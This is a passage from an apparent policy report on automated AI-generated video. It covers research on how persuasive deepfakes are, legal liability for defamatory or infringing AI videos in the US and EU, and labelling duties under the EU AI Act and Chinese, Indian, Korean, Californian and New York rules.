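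The effects look smaller when researchers compare deepfakes with text. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues in which 443 people encountered invented scandals about real politicians. Of those who only read a scandal, 6 percent later said they remembered the event, compared with 14 percent for a student's homemade audio or video and 25 percent for deepfakes made with a paid service. Video therefore created more false memories than text, but it wasn't consistently better at changing opinions. One paid-service deepfake reduced willingness to vote for Simon Harris by 23 percent, while deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting. When asked, more than three quarters of participants picked out the false stories. However, they had seen each deepfake only once, and people often encounter real rumors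 repeatedly.

*Let's Get Reel*, a preregistered experiment from September 2026 (the researchers recorded their plans in advance), also found no advantage for video. An AI-generated video about foreign policy changed people's preferences no more than a long written version did, and slightly less than text with AI-generated pictures. The researchers had expected the video to do best. Experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020 had similarly found deepfakes no more deceptive than other fake news, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, but deepfakes were much cruder then.

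The Carter experiment compared a false confession with no confession, while the other studies compared the same claim in different forms, so their findings don't conflict. Together they suggest that a false claim can change beliefs a great deal when people know little about the subject, and that presenting it as a video adds little to that effect.

This may not hold outside the laboratory, where nobody has to read the text. Researchers quoted by Tech Policy Press point out that video may attract more attention in a social media feed, and so could have a larger effect overall even if it is hardly more persuasive. The more realistic worry about automated channels seems to be that their false videos could reach people who would never have read a false article, even if they are no more convincing.

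Viewers trust videos less when they look or sound wrong. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 365 Americans a seven-minute lesson about viruses, in some cases with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The flaws in the synthetic versions made the lesson less credible but had little effect on how much people learned from it. This lesson was accurate, but if people absorb false claims in the same way, distrust will protect them less than they might expect. The researchers made the videos with 2023 tools, and newer tools leave fewer flaws to notice.

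People may also reject a fake for reasons unrelated to how it looks or sounds. In March 2024 a news presenter posted an AI-generated recording of what he said was Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, talking to a deputy. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. Most of the distrust came from people whose political views conflicted with the post. Some commenters believed the recording but rejected what the presenter said about it. This was one audio clip, and people who comment on political posts aren't typical viewers. But the comments suggest that some of the people who distrusted the recording would have believed a similar fake that suited their politics.

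### Doubt about genuine footage

Viewers who become suspicious of video also start to reject genuine footage. In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants accepted only about 48 percent of real nature clips as real. In the Irish experiment, 33 percent of participants called a true story fake. People caught on camera doing something wrong can take advantage of this doubt by dismissing the footage as AI-generated, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

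Watching AI-generated videos may make people more doubtful of human-made ones. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, showed one group AI-generated videos and another group human-made ones, then showed both groups human-made videos. The first group reported more doubt about the later videos' authenticity and less confidence in their own judgments, even though the researchers had disclosed which videos were AI-generated. The study had only 100 participants and doesn't show how long the doubt lasts.

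The rarer AI video is, the more of this suspicion falls on genuine footage. Suppose 10 out of 100 clips in a feed are AI-generated, and viewers judge all 100 as accurately as the volunteers in *DF26* did. They would catch about 5 of the AI clips and wrongly reject about 22 of the 90 real ones, so four out of five clips they called fake would be genuine. People scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious than people in a detection test, so they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fakes.

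## Who is liable when nobody watched the video before it was published?

The operator is usually liable for a harmful automated video, whether or not anyone watched it first. A client who commissioned the video may share that liability. In the United States, it is much harder to win a case against the company that built the model or the platform that hosts the video.

Suppose a chain of gyms pays an operator to run a fitness channel. The pipeline publishes a video with a false claim that a named local trainer sold steroids to teenagers. The next scene shows a generated Batman lifting weights. The trainer has a defamation claim, Batman's owner has a copyright claim, and each has to decide whom to sue.

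### The operator

Nobody can sue the software. Courts hear claims against people and organizations, such as companies, that the law treats as persons. An AI system has no such status and owns nothing that could pay damages. In a 1984 case about defective baseball pitching machines, a US appeals court remarked that robots cannot be sued.

Owners rarely avoid liability by blaming their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

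The operator's ignorance of what the video contained is no defense to copyright infringement and may not defeat the trainer's claim. It could defeat a senator's claim, which requires actual malice.

Operators who re-cut existing footage face another risk if the software crops out credits or logos. US law separately prohibits removing or falsifying the information that identifies a work's owner, even if the work isn't registered, with penalties of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) describes a Connecticut jury's $75.3 million verdict against Course Hero, a study site that replaced a university's ownership information with its own branding. Only $114.85 of the verdict was for copyright infringement. But these penalties depend on what the defendant knew or intended, so an operator who didn't realize the software was cropping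 credits would have a defense until someone complained.

### Who did the copying?

The operator might argue that the model provider copied Batman, since its generator drew him. The provider would reply that it only supplied a tool. US courts settle such disputes with the doctrine of volitional conduct, under which the direct infringer is whoever's conduct directly caused the copying. If a customer photocopies a novel in a copy shop, the customer is normally the infringer, not the shop. According to the National Law Review, courts have looked for causation rather than conscious copying, so the word "volitional" is misleading.

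In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California applied the doctrine to generative AI in *Barkley and Associates, Inc. v. Quizlet, Inc*, one of the few rulings to do so. Students had uploaded a publisher's nursing-exam materials to Quizlet, a study site, whose AI tools turned them into summaries and practice questions. The publisher produced screenshots of the AI's answers, but the prompts in them were for new questions based on "this barkley flashcard set". Judge Wesley Hsu ruled for Quizlet because the users had chosen the material and told the software what to do with it.

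The ruling is less helpful to video generators than it first appears. Quizlet's users supplied the protected text themselves, but an operator who types "fitness motivation" supplies nothing owned by Batman's copyright holder. Hsu also relied on a dissent in a 2014 Supreme Court case about Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television over the internet. The majority held Aereo directly liable, even though its subscribers chose what to watch.

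The studios' suit against MiniMax is a closer comparison. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios allege that Hailuo's output often included costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt hadn't specified. If they prove this, MiniMax will have a harder time arguing that users alone determined what Hailuo copied.

Perplexity, an AI search company, has made a similar argument about text. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the company attributes any infringing answers to its users' queries. It relies on a 2008 decision about a cable company's remote video recorders, which held that the customer made the copy by pressing the button. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* notes that courts had not yet evaluated this theory for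 a generative AI search engine.

The doctrine is harder to apply when an agent writes the prompts. Sean Pager, a law professor at Michigan State University, expects a user's liability to depend in most cases on the particular prompt. But the gym channel's operator typed only "fitness motivation", and the agent wrote the prompt for a muscular man in a black cape and pointed mask, so no person chose Batman. A court would probably treat the agent's prompt as the operator's, because the operator set up the agent and put it to work. That argument is weaker if one company supplies both the agent and the generator, as ByteDance does with Xiao Yun Que and Seedance, because the company's software then produces both the prompt and the picture, and the customer supplies only a topic.

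*A Deep Look at Copyright’s Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) treats the doctrine as a question of proximate cause, meaning whether the conduct is closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability. It also considers whether a developer's precautions should count. They seem relevant, since a provider that blocks requests for Batman can better argue that a customer caused any copy that gets through.

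However courts resolve this, the operator is unlikely to escape liability. Publishing a copy can infringe copyright separately from making it, and the operator built the pipeline to publish. Courts have excused companies whose automated systems respond to other people's commands, but here only the operator gives the commands. The main dispute is whether the model provider is also liable.

In Germany, the music-rights society GEMA sued the music generator Suno, relying on outputs it had obtained with prompts that gave only a song's lyrics, style and title. Conventus Law reports that the court traced the copied melodies to the model, because the prompts didn't specify them, and rejected Suno's argument that GEMA had provoked the results. Chinese courts have disagreed about the right test for liability. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes one approach, in which a provider's liability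 depends on its involvement and how much control it has over both the prompts and the results.

### The client

The gym chain didn't make the video, but it could be liable for the copyright infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise the operator's work and benefited financially from the infringement. This is called vicarious liability, and it can apply even if the chain didn't know about the copying.

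A jury held Disney vicariously liable after a contractor working on its 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast* used visual-effects software that infringed another company's copyright. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025), the trial judge overturned the verdict for lack of evidence that Disney could in practice have supervised the infringing conduct, but an appeals court reversed that decision. Debevoise's *Practical Considerations for Managing IP Risk in AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites the case as a warning to companies that use AI vendors.

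A client's right to approve each video could count against it as evidence of control. That gives clients a reason not to ask for approval, which is a problem when the operator isn't checking the videos either. Still, a review that removes a copyrighted character such as Batman before publication protects the client better than a good argument that it didn't supervise the operator.

The trainer would need a different argument against the gym, since clients generally aren't liable for defamation by an independent contractor. He would have a stronger case if the gym had requested or approved the accusation, or reposted the video on its own account.

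### The model provider after *Cox v. Sony*

Even if the operator is the direct infringer, the model provider could be liable for contributing to the infringement. The Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove in March 2026.

Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent Cox 163,148 notices that subscribers' connections had been used to share music illegally. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music owners $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

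In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' infringement. Under the majority opinion, a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as some file-sharing companies had done in their marketing, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. The Betamax video recorder passed the second test in 1984 because people could lawfully record programs to watch later. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough, and neither is failing to stop them.

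Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have left open liability for knowingly aiding infringement. Under the new rule, she pointed out, an internet provider could safely sign up a customer who admitted that a rival had cut him off for piracy. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the decision seems to reject a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which anyone who knew about infringement and materially contributed to it could be held liable.

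News publishers suing OpenAI soon dropped the part of their case that depended on the old test, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). A video generator also has many lawful uses, so Batman's owner would probably have to show that the provider encouraged people to copy protected characters.

MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used the studios' characters in its advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote Hailuo with those characters. The judge held that such targeted advertising, if proved, was enough to show that MiniMax encouraged infringement.

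Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes other early rulings. In one case, authors allege that the chipmaker Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. The judge let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use, even though Nvidia's wider AI toolkit has many. A video company could face a similar claim over a preset or add-on that did nothing except imitate *Star Wars*.

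In the other case, a photographer said he had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 takedown notices and that it had ignored them. The judge let his claims proceed, distinguishing the case from Cox's because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That decision is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and inaction aren't enough for liability. In a separate case brought by music companies, X Corp. (2026) argues that the new rule bars their only surviving claim.

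Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* raises the possibility that courts will stretch other kinds of liability to fill the gap left by *Cox*. They could do so because the Supreme Court didn't consider vicarious liability, and the decision doesn't protect a company that makes the copy itself.

### The dispute in the Midjourney case

In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the studios' contributory infringement claim. It argued that some users' misuse of a service doesn't make the provider liable, and that the studios haven't alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading *Cox* and that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s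 Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

The two sides largely agree that encouragement is the test, but disagree about whether the studios have alleged enough of it. Midjourney seems right that *Cox* isn't limited to internet providers, since the court wrote its rule for any "provider of a service". But the MiniMax ruling shows that an AI company can still lose under that rule because of its advertising. Unless the studios can point to similar promotion by Midjourney, their contributory claim looks weaker than the one against MiniMax.

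Another argument for holding AI companies responsible is that, unlike internet providers, they design models that generate new material and can remove protected works from the training data, as *Contributory Copyright Infringement* points out. The difference is real, but under *Cox* a company isn't contributorily liable merely because it could have prevented infringement. The argument works better for direct infringement, because a company that chose the training data and built the model arguably caused the copy. Midjourney's motion doesn't challenge the direct infringement claim, so the studios can pursue it even if they lose on contributory infringement.

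### Platforms and Section 230

The trainer probably can't sue the platform in the United States. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied this immunity to defamation claims even when someone had told the platform the post was false. The trainer can ask the platform to remove the video, but the platform generally has no legal duty to comply.

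Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from federal copyright claims, and courts disagree about whether it blocks claims under state right-of-publicity laws. Batman's copyright owner can send a takedown notice, and a platform that removes the video promptly and meets certain other conditions doesn't owe damages for hosting it. Quizlet qualified for this protection after removing 3,881 sets of study materials. A platform has less protection for material it chooses itself. In a case about Eminem's songs, a judge let a direct infringement claim proceed over 243 compositions that Meta allegedly stored in its own music libraries, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026).

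The operator might try to use Section 230 too, because it also protects users who repost other people's material. They could argue that the model provider supplied the false accusation and they only passed it on. This is unlikely to work, because the immunity doesn't cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material, and the operator chose the topic, set up the pipeline and turned the script into a video.

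The same phrase makes it doubtful that Section 230 protects a company when its own model generates the falsehood. The argument for immunity is that a model's output depends on a user's prompt and on text that other people wrote. In 2016 an appeals court held that Google was immune for an automated search snippet that ran two unrelated court cases together and made a man look like a child abuser. But Google had copied those words from another website, whereas nobody else had made the claim ChatGPT generated that Mark Walters had embezzled money.

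At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the immunity wouldn't cover poetry or polemics written by AI. His remark wasn't binding, and courts have not settled the question. OpenAI won the Walters case on other grounds. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit against Meta over scam advertisements that used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. Forrest had alleged that Meta's advertising tools helped shape the advertisements, which could make Meta partly responsible for their content.

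Video platforms increasingly supply video generators too. Google, for example, owns both YouTube and Veo, so it could be immune from liability for hosting the gym's video but not for generating it.

### Hosts in the European Union

The trainer would have more power over the platform in Europe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is protected from liability for illegal content only if it doesn't know about the content or acts quickly once it finds out. A sufficiently precise notice can give it that knowledge. Hosts don't have to monitor everything users upload, so the platform isn't liable just because it failed to catch the video first.

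Copyright rules are stricter. Large video-sharing platforms are directly liable for infringing uploads unless they have made their best efforts to get permission, block works that rights holders have identified, and remove infringing copies after notice.

Data-protection law may require checks before publication too. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Romanian classified-ads site that had hosted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, even though the site had removed it within an hour. The court held that such a site must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and can't use the hosting exemption to avoid that duty. It is unclear how far this applies to video platforms.

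### Contracts and insurance

Contracts can change who ends up paying, usually through an indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses), but they don't stop the trainer or Batman's owner from suing the operator.

Film companies traditionally get such promises from their visual-effects vendors, along with insurance. By contrast, Loeb & Loeb's *AI in Content Creation* (2026) reports that the standard terms for AI tools typically supply them "as is", require the customer to indemnify the provider, and cap the provider's liability at the fees paid, or at hundreds or thousands of dollars. Under a fees-paid cap, an operator who paid $200 for a generator might recover $200 toward a $150,000 judgment.

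Larger customers can negotiate better terms, and some business plans promise to cover copyright claims over the output. But Debevoise warns that many of these promises exclude output that the customer has modified or generated from a prompt that broke the provider's rules. An automated pipeline trims clips and adds music to nearly every video, which could count as modification, and its agent may break a rule in a prompt that nobody reads.

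The gym chain will probably want the operator to guarantee that the videos don't infringe or defame anyone. An operator who signs without checking the videos is promising something they don't know to be true. The guarantee is also worth little to the chain if the operator has no money or insurance.

Insurance is becoming harder to rely on. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These can remove cover for defamation and for copyright infringement in advertisements. Standard policies already exclude much of that cover for publishers and broadcasters, so a channel operator may need specialist media insurance.

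### Does automation leave a gap?

Automation leaves little gap in copyright liability, because ignorance is no defense. The clearest gap is in defamation of public figures. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper publisher whose reporter had described a widow's mood and expression as if he had met her, although she hadn't been at home. The reporter knew this was false, and the publisher was liable for his conduct. If a model invents the same details, there may be no employee who knew they were false.

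Other claims fail because the claimant can't find the operator or the operator can't pay. DFRLab, for example, didn't name anyone behind the YouTube network that published invented war news. A copyright owner can get a subpoena for an uploader's identity without filing a lawsuit, but the trainer would generally have to sue an unnamed defendant first and then ask the court to help identify them. Cheap production lets an anonymous operator create many more of these problems, though they aren't unique to AI.

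One proposed solution is strict liability, which would make operators pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended it for high-risk AI systems, together with compulsory insurance. The argument for it is that operators profit from skipping review, so they should pay when that causes harm. The argument against it is that it would treat a careful operator like a reckless one, and might deter people from making lawful videos about crime or politics. It would also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court has barred defamation liability without fault, at least on matters of public concern.

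Product-liability law helps only in part. New EU rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not harm to the trainer's reputation or infringement of the copyright in Batman.

A duty to keep logs would be easier to justify. The operator would have to save the brief, the agent's prompts, the sources, any check results and the complaints received. Batman's owner could find out how the character got into the video, and a senator could see whether the operator had ignored earlier warnings about false accusations. The software already produces much of this information, so keeping it should cost little. The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, which wouldn't cover an ordinary video channel.

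Logs could expose confidential sources and personal data, so the law would need to limit who could see them and how long operators kept them. Dishonest operators might also delete them. A 2022 European Commission proposal, withdrawn in 2025, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume certain facts against a defendant who refused. A similar rule for automated channels would make deleting logs risky, but only for operators whom claimants could identify.

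## What does the law require viewers to be told?

In the European Union, a professional operator who publishes realistic AI-generated video must tell viewers that it is artificial. The United States has no such general rule. New York requires a notice in some advertisements, California requires model providers to embed hidden information in the file, and federal law bans deceptive advertising whether or not AI made it. Neither EU nor US law requires an operator to tell viewers that nobody watched the video before publication.

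### Marks for software, labels for people

The EU rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of an AI system, usually the company behind the video generator, must mark its output so that software can recognize it as AI-made. The deployer, who uses the system under their own authority for professional purposes, must label deepfakes so that viewers can recognize them without software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both duties. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what Article 50 means. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, the Commission published the guidelines less than two weeks before the duties began.

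A provider must mark its output and give people who come across that output a way to detect the marks. As far as current technology allows, the marks must be accurate, survive alteration and work with other companies' systems. A voluntary code of practice describes techniques that the Commission accepts. A video with sound needs marks in both the pictures and the audio, but unfinished clips inside a production workflow don't need any.

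The marking duty doesn't cover some automated editing. Minor cropping, color correction, noise reduction and automatic transitions count as standard editing, and software that only selects or arranges existing material doesn't generate anything. If WeVisCut finds old photographs and puts them in order, the photographs probably don't need a mark, but a synthetic narration does.

Operators who use open models may have to do the marking themselves. The marking duty covers complete AI systems, even those under a free license, but the European Commission doesn't apply it to a model that has yet to be built into a system. An operator who downloads such a model, builds a pipeline around it and runs it under their own name is probably a provider as well as a deployer. The same is probably true of an operator who retrains a rented generator on a house style and runs the modified version under their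 own name. These operators can rely on marks the original developer built in, but must be able to show that those marks comply.

Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Deployers got no extension and have had to label deepfakes since 2 August, except those they made before that date.

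### Who has to label the video

The operator is the deployer even without technical control over the software. The European Commission interprets authority as taking responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. Someone who rents a generator, can't see how it works and lets an agent write every prompt has still made that decision. Otherwise, operators could avoid the duty by automating more of the work.

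The duty to label deepfakes covers only professional use. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* exempts people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media, but not those who regularly earn money from doing so. Even a teenager with a monetized channel may therefore need to label them. Operators outside Europe are also covered if they can foresee that people in the EU will watch, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to meet that test.

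A platform that only carries other people's videos is not a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels but can't fine them under Article 50 for a user's missing label. Separately, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce risks such as election disinformation, which they may do partly by prominently marking deceptive video.

A client isn't a deployer either if it commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. The gym chain that hired an operator to run its fitness channel would have no duty to viewers under Article 50 if it asked only for weekly videos. If it specified an AI-generated trainer and controlled how the operator used one, its argument that it isn't a deployer would be much weaker.

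### The deepfake test

The Commission breaks the legal definition of a deepfake into four parts. The image, sound or video must closely resemble its subject. The subject must be "existing", and must be a person, object, place, event or other entity, such as an animal. Finally, the content must falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful.

The Commission interprets "existing" much more broadly than in ordinary speech, to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A realistic video of an invented flood victim can therefore be a deepfake, but a video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. An operator could reasonably object that the legislature wrote "existing" and not "plausible", and a court might agree. But the narrower reading would exclude many of the videos most likely to fool people, including those on the YouTube channel that invented murders and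 their victims.

A video can be a deepfake even if everything in it is accurate, because it is enough that it falsely appears authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, such as whether real people took part, while truthfulness concerns whether it is factually correct. The AI-generated scenes of Nicolás Maduro's capture would have needed a label even if they had matched the real operation in every detail, because viewers could have taken them for real footage.

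The test is objective and depends on how the video is likely to appear to its audience, given its realism, its message and where people will see it, not on whether the operator intended to deceive anyone. This matters for fully automated production because, if the law required intent, an operator who never watched the video could claim to have had no intention about it, much as they can under the American rule of actual malice.

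When judging whether a video is a deepfake, an operator must consider everyone who is reasonably likely to watch it, rather than an average viewer. That includes children and older people who know less about AI, and it may be enough that the video would fool them. Viewers' expectations also matter. Cinema audiences don't expect every background to be real, so a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie isn't a deepfake. A film with a wholly AI-generated actor, or a real one made to look 30 years younger, probably is.

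The test works less well for real footage that misleads. If VideoAgent uses a real clip of the wrong flood, nothing in the clip is AI-generated, and the software may only have trimmed it. An authority could argue that the edited sequence as a whole is a manipulated video, since the Commission requires machine-readable marks on composite clips that change how events appear. That argument is untested, and videos from the cheapest pipelines, which re-cut existing footage, may often not need a label.

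### The label, and the lighter rule for art and satire

A deepfake label must be clear to viewers without a special tool or any extra action, so the provider's hidden mark doesn't satisfy the operator's duty. Viewers must get the label by the time they first see the content. Where possible, the operator should repeat it if people are likely to join partway through, as they are with a livestream. A label buried in the terms of use or under several menus doesn't count. An operator can use a platform's own AI label if it is clear enough, but is still responsible if it isn't.

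If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the operator must still disclose a deepfake in it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's examples include a film with a digital replica of a dead actor and an obviously humorous picture of a politician. This lighter rule doesn't remove anyone else's rights, so the actor's estate can still object.

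The word "evidently" excludes many videos. An operator can't wait for a complaint before calling a video fiction, and a work that is both informative and creative falls under the ordinary rule. The creator of the invented murders presented his fiction as true crime, so he would have needed an ordinary label. The Commission also excludes realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes shared on social media, and a video in which a synthetic influencer only demonstrates a sponsored product.

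### What human review changes

Under Article 50, a deployer who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment, must disclose that AI wrote it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Human review does not remove the duty to label a deepfake.

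The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. An editor must be able to approve, change or reject the text on those grounds. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough, so the three language models that criticize each draft in *One Sentence, One Drama* would not meet this requirement, however good their criticism was. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor approves the text, the exemption no longer applies.

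This last condition is a problem for an automated pipeline. An operator might have a doctor check a script about vaccines and then let an agent shorten it to fit the pictures. If the agent cuts "in rare cases" from a sentence about side effects, the doctor has not reviewed the published version.

A video's words can fall under different rules depending on whether viewers read or hear them. The Commission defines text as something people read and audio as something they hear. A script that stays inside the pipeline isn't published text. Subtitles and a written description probably are if they inform the public about something of public interest, but proper review can exempt them from labeling. Narration is audio, so the deepfake test applies to it instead. A cloned voice of a real newsreader would meet that test. An invented but natural-sounding voice might too, because the Commission counts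 realistic AI personas as persons. A cloned voice used for a fictional character is not a deepfake if nobody is misled about who is speaking. An operator who has an expert check a sentence could therefore leave it unlabeled as a subtitle but still need a label for the voice that reads it aloud.

The different treatment of text and video has a reasonable explanation. Readers of an article mainly need to know whether it is accurate and who is responsible for it, and an editor can provide both. An editor can also confirm that a generated scene is accurate, but can't turn it into a recording of the event. Still, operators must put the same label on their deepfakes whether they pay for careful review or do none. Viewers can't tell which deepfakes were reviewed, so Article 50 gives video operators little reason to pay for review.

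### Fines

The maximum fine for violating Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two applies. A channel with a turnover of €200,000 would face a fine of at most €6,000, which might be less than it earns from one successful series. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to them.

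### China, India and South Korea

China's labeling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms more responsibility for labeling. AI services must add hidden information to the file and, where the output could confuse people, a visible label. For video, the visible label goes on the opening frame and near the player. Anyone who uploads AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check files for the hidden information. If a platform finds signs of AI in an undeclared video, it must label the video as suspected AI content. Article 50, by contrast, relies on the operator to judge whether a video is a deepfake.

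India also relies on platforms. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, large social media companies must ask uploaders whether realistic content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content prominently. The government first proposed that labels cover at least 10 percent of the picture, but dropped the figure after objections. The same rules give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order.

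South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI products or services to disclose AI output, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes and some flexibility for art. The duty generally does not cover someone who merely uses such a service to make videos, so it would usually apply to the model provider and not the operator. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In December 2025 it also announced plans to make advertisers label AI-generated advertisements.

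### California's hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act also applies mainly to model providers. When it took effect on 2 August 2026, it covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and required providers to give customers the option of a visible label. An amendment enacted on 30 September, effective immediately, extended the act to any generative AI system publicly accessible in California, regardless of its number of users, and removed the requirement to offer a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

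The hidden disclosure remains, and it must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the particular file. It must also be extremely difficult to remove, and providers must offer a free tool for reading it. These requirements resemble the EU's marking duty. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that worked on marking for the EU code credit the Californian law with helping them define and negotiate the European rules.

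The act doesn't require an operator to tell viewers anything. As it stood in August, it required large platforms to detect this information and show it to users from 1 January 2027, and camera makers to offer a similar disclosure for genuine recordings from 2028 (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026)). Until platforms do this, viewers in California have to suspect a video and test it themselves. State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation for each day it continues, but viewers can't sue.

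### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York, by contrast, requires a visible notice, but only in advertising. Since 9 June 2026, a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services has had to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in it. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines this as a digital asset intended to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognizable as any real individual. The law therefore doesn't cover a fake Tom Cruise, though his right of publicity still applies. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

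The duty applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the law doesn't cover advertisers who merely should have known, and that legislators deleted wording that would have counted the knowledge of an agent or employee. A shoe company that lets a pipeline publish hundreds of advertisements without watching any could argue that it didn't know which of them contained artificial people. The law firm still recommends keeping records, because a court is unlikely to excuse deliberate ignorance. A company that bought a service with a name like "AI models for your ads" would also find it hard to claim that it knew nothing.

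New York and the EU also place responsibility on different parties. In the EU, the duty normally falls on the operator who uses the AI, and a client who lets the operator choose the method is exempt. Croke Fairchild thinks the better reading of New York's law puts primary responsibility on the brand, because an outside agency doesn't deal in the advertised product. But the law covers a business that "produces or creates" the advertisement, so a brand that outsourced all the work might argue that it did neither. Until a court decides, the contract between the brand and the agency should specify who adds the notice.

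California's governor signed a similar law on 16 September 2026. It will require clear disclosure when advertisements use AI-generated performers (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026), starting in January 2027 (Satellifacts' *Les publicités produites par IA devront le mentionner*, 2026). The advertising industry opposed it as a severe burden on "ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026). That seems exaggerated when an advertiser only has to add a short caption, but less so when it has to check thousands of automated videos.

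### Deceptive advertising

An advertisement can carry the correct AI label and still be illegal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, even if the advertiser didn't intend to. If an AI-generated video shows a phone as waterproof and the real phone isn't, a notice that AI made the video doesn't correct the claim.

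An FTC rule has also banned fake reviews and testimonials since October 2024. A business may not create a testimonial from a customer who doesn't exist, and it can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if it knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule. Croke Fairchild warns that labeling the customer as synthetic doesn't make the testimonial legal, because the endorsement itself is the violation.

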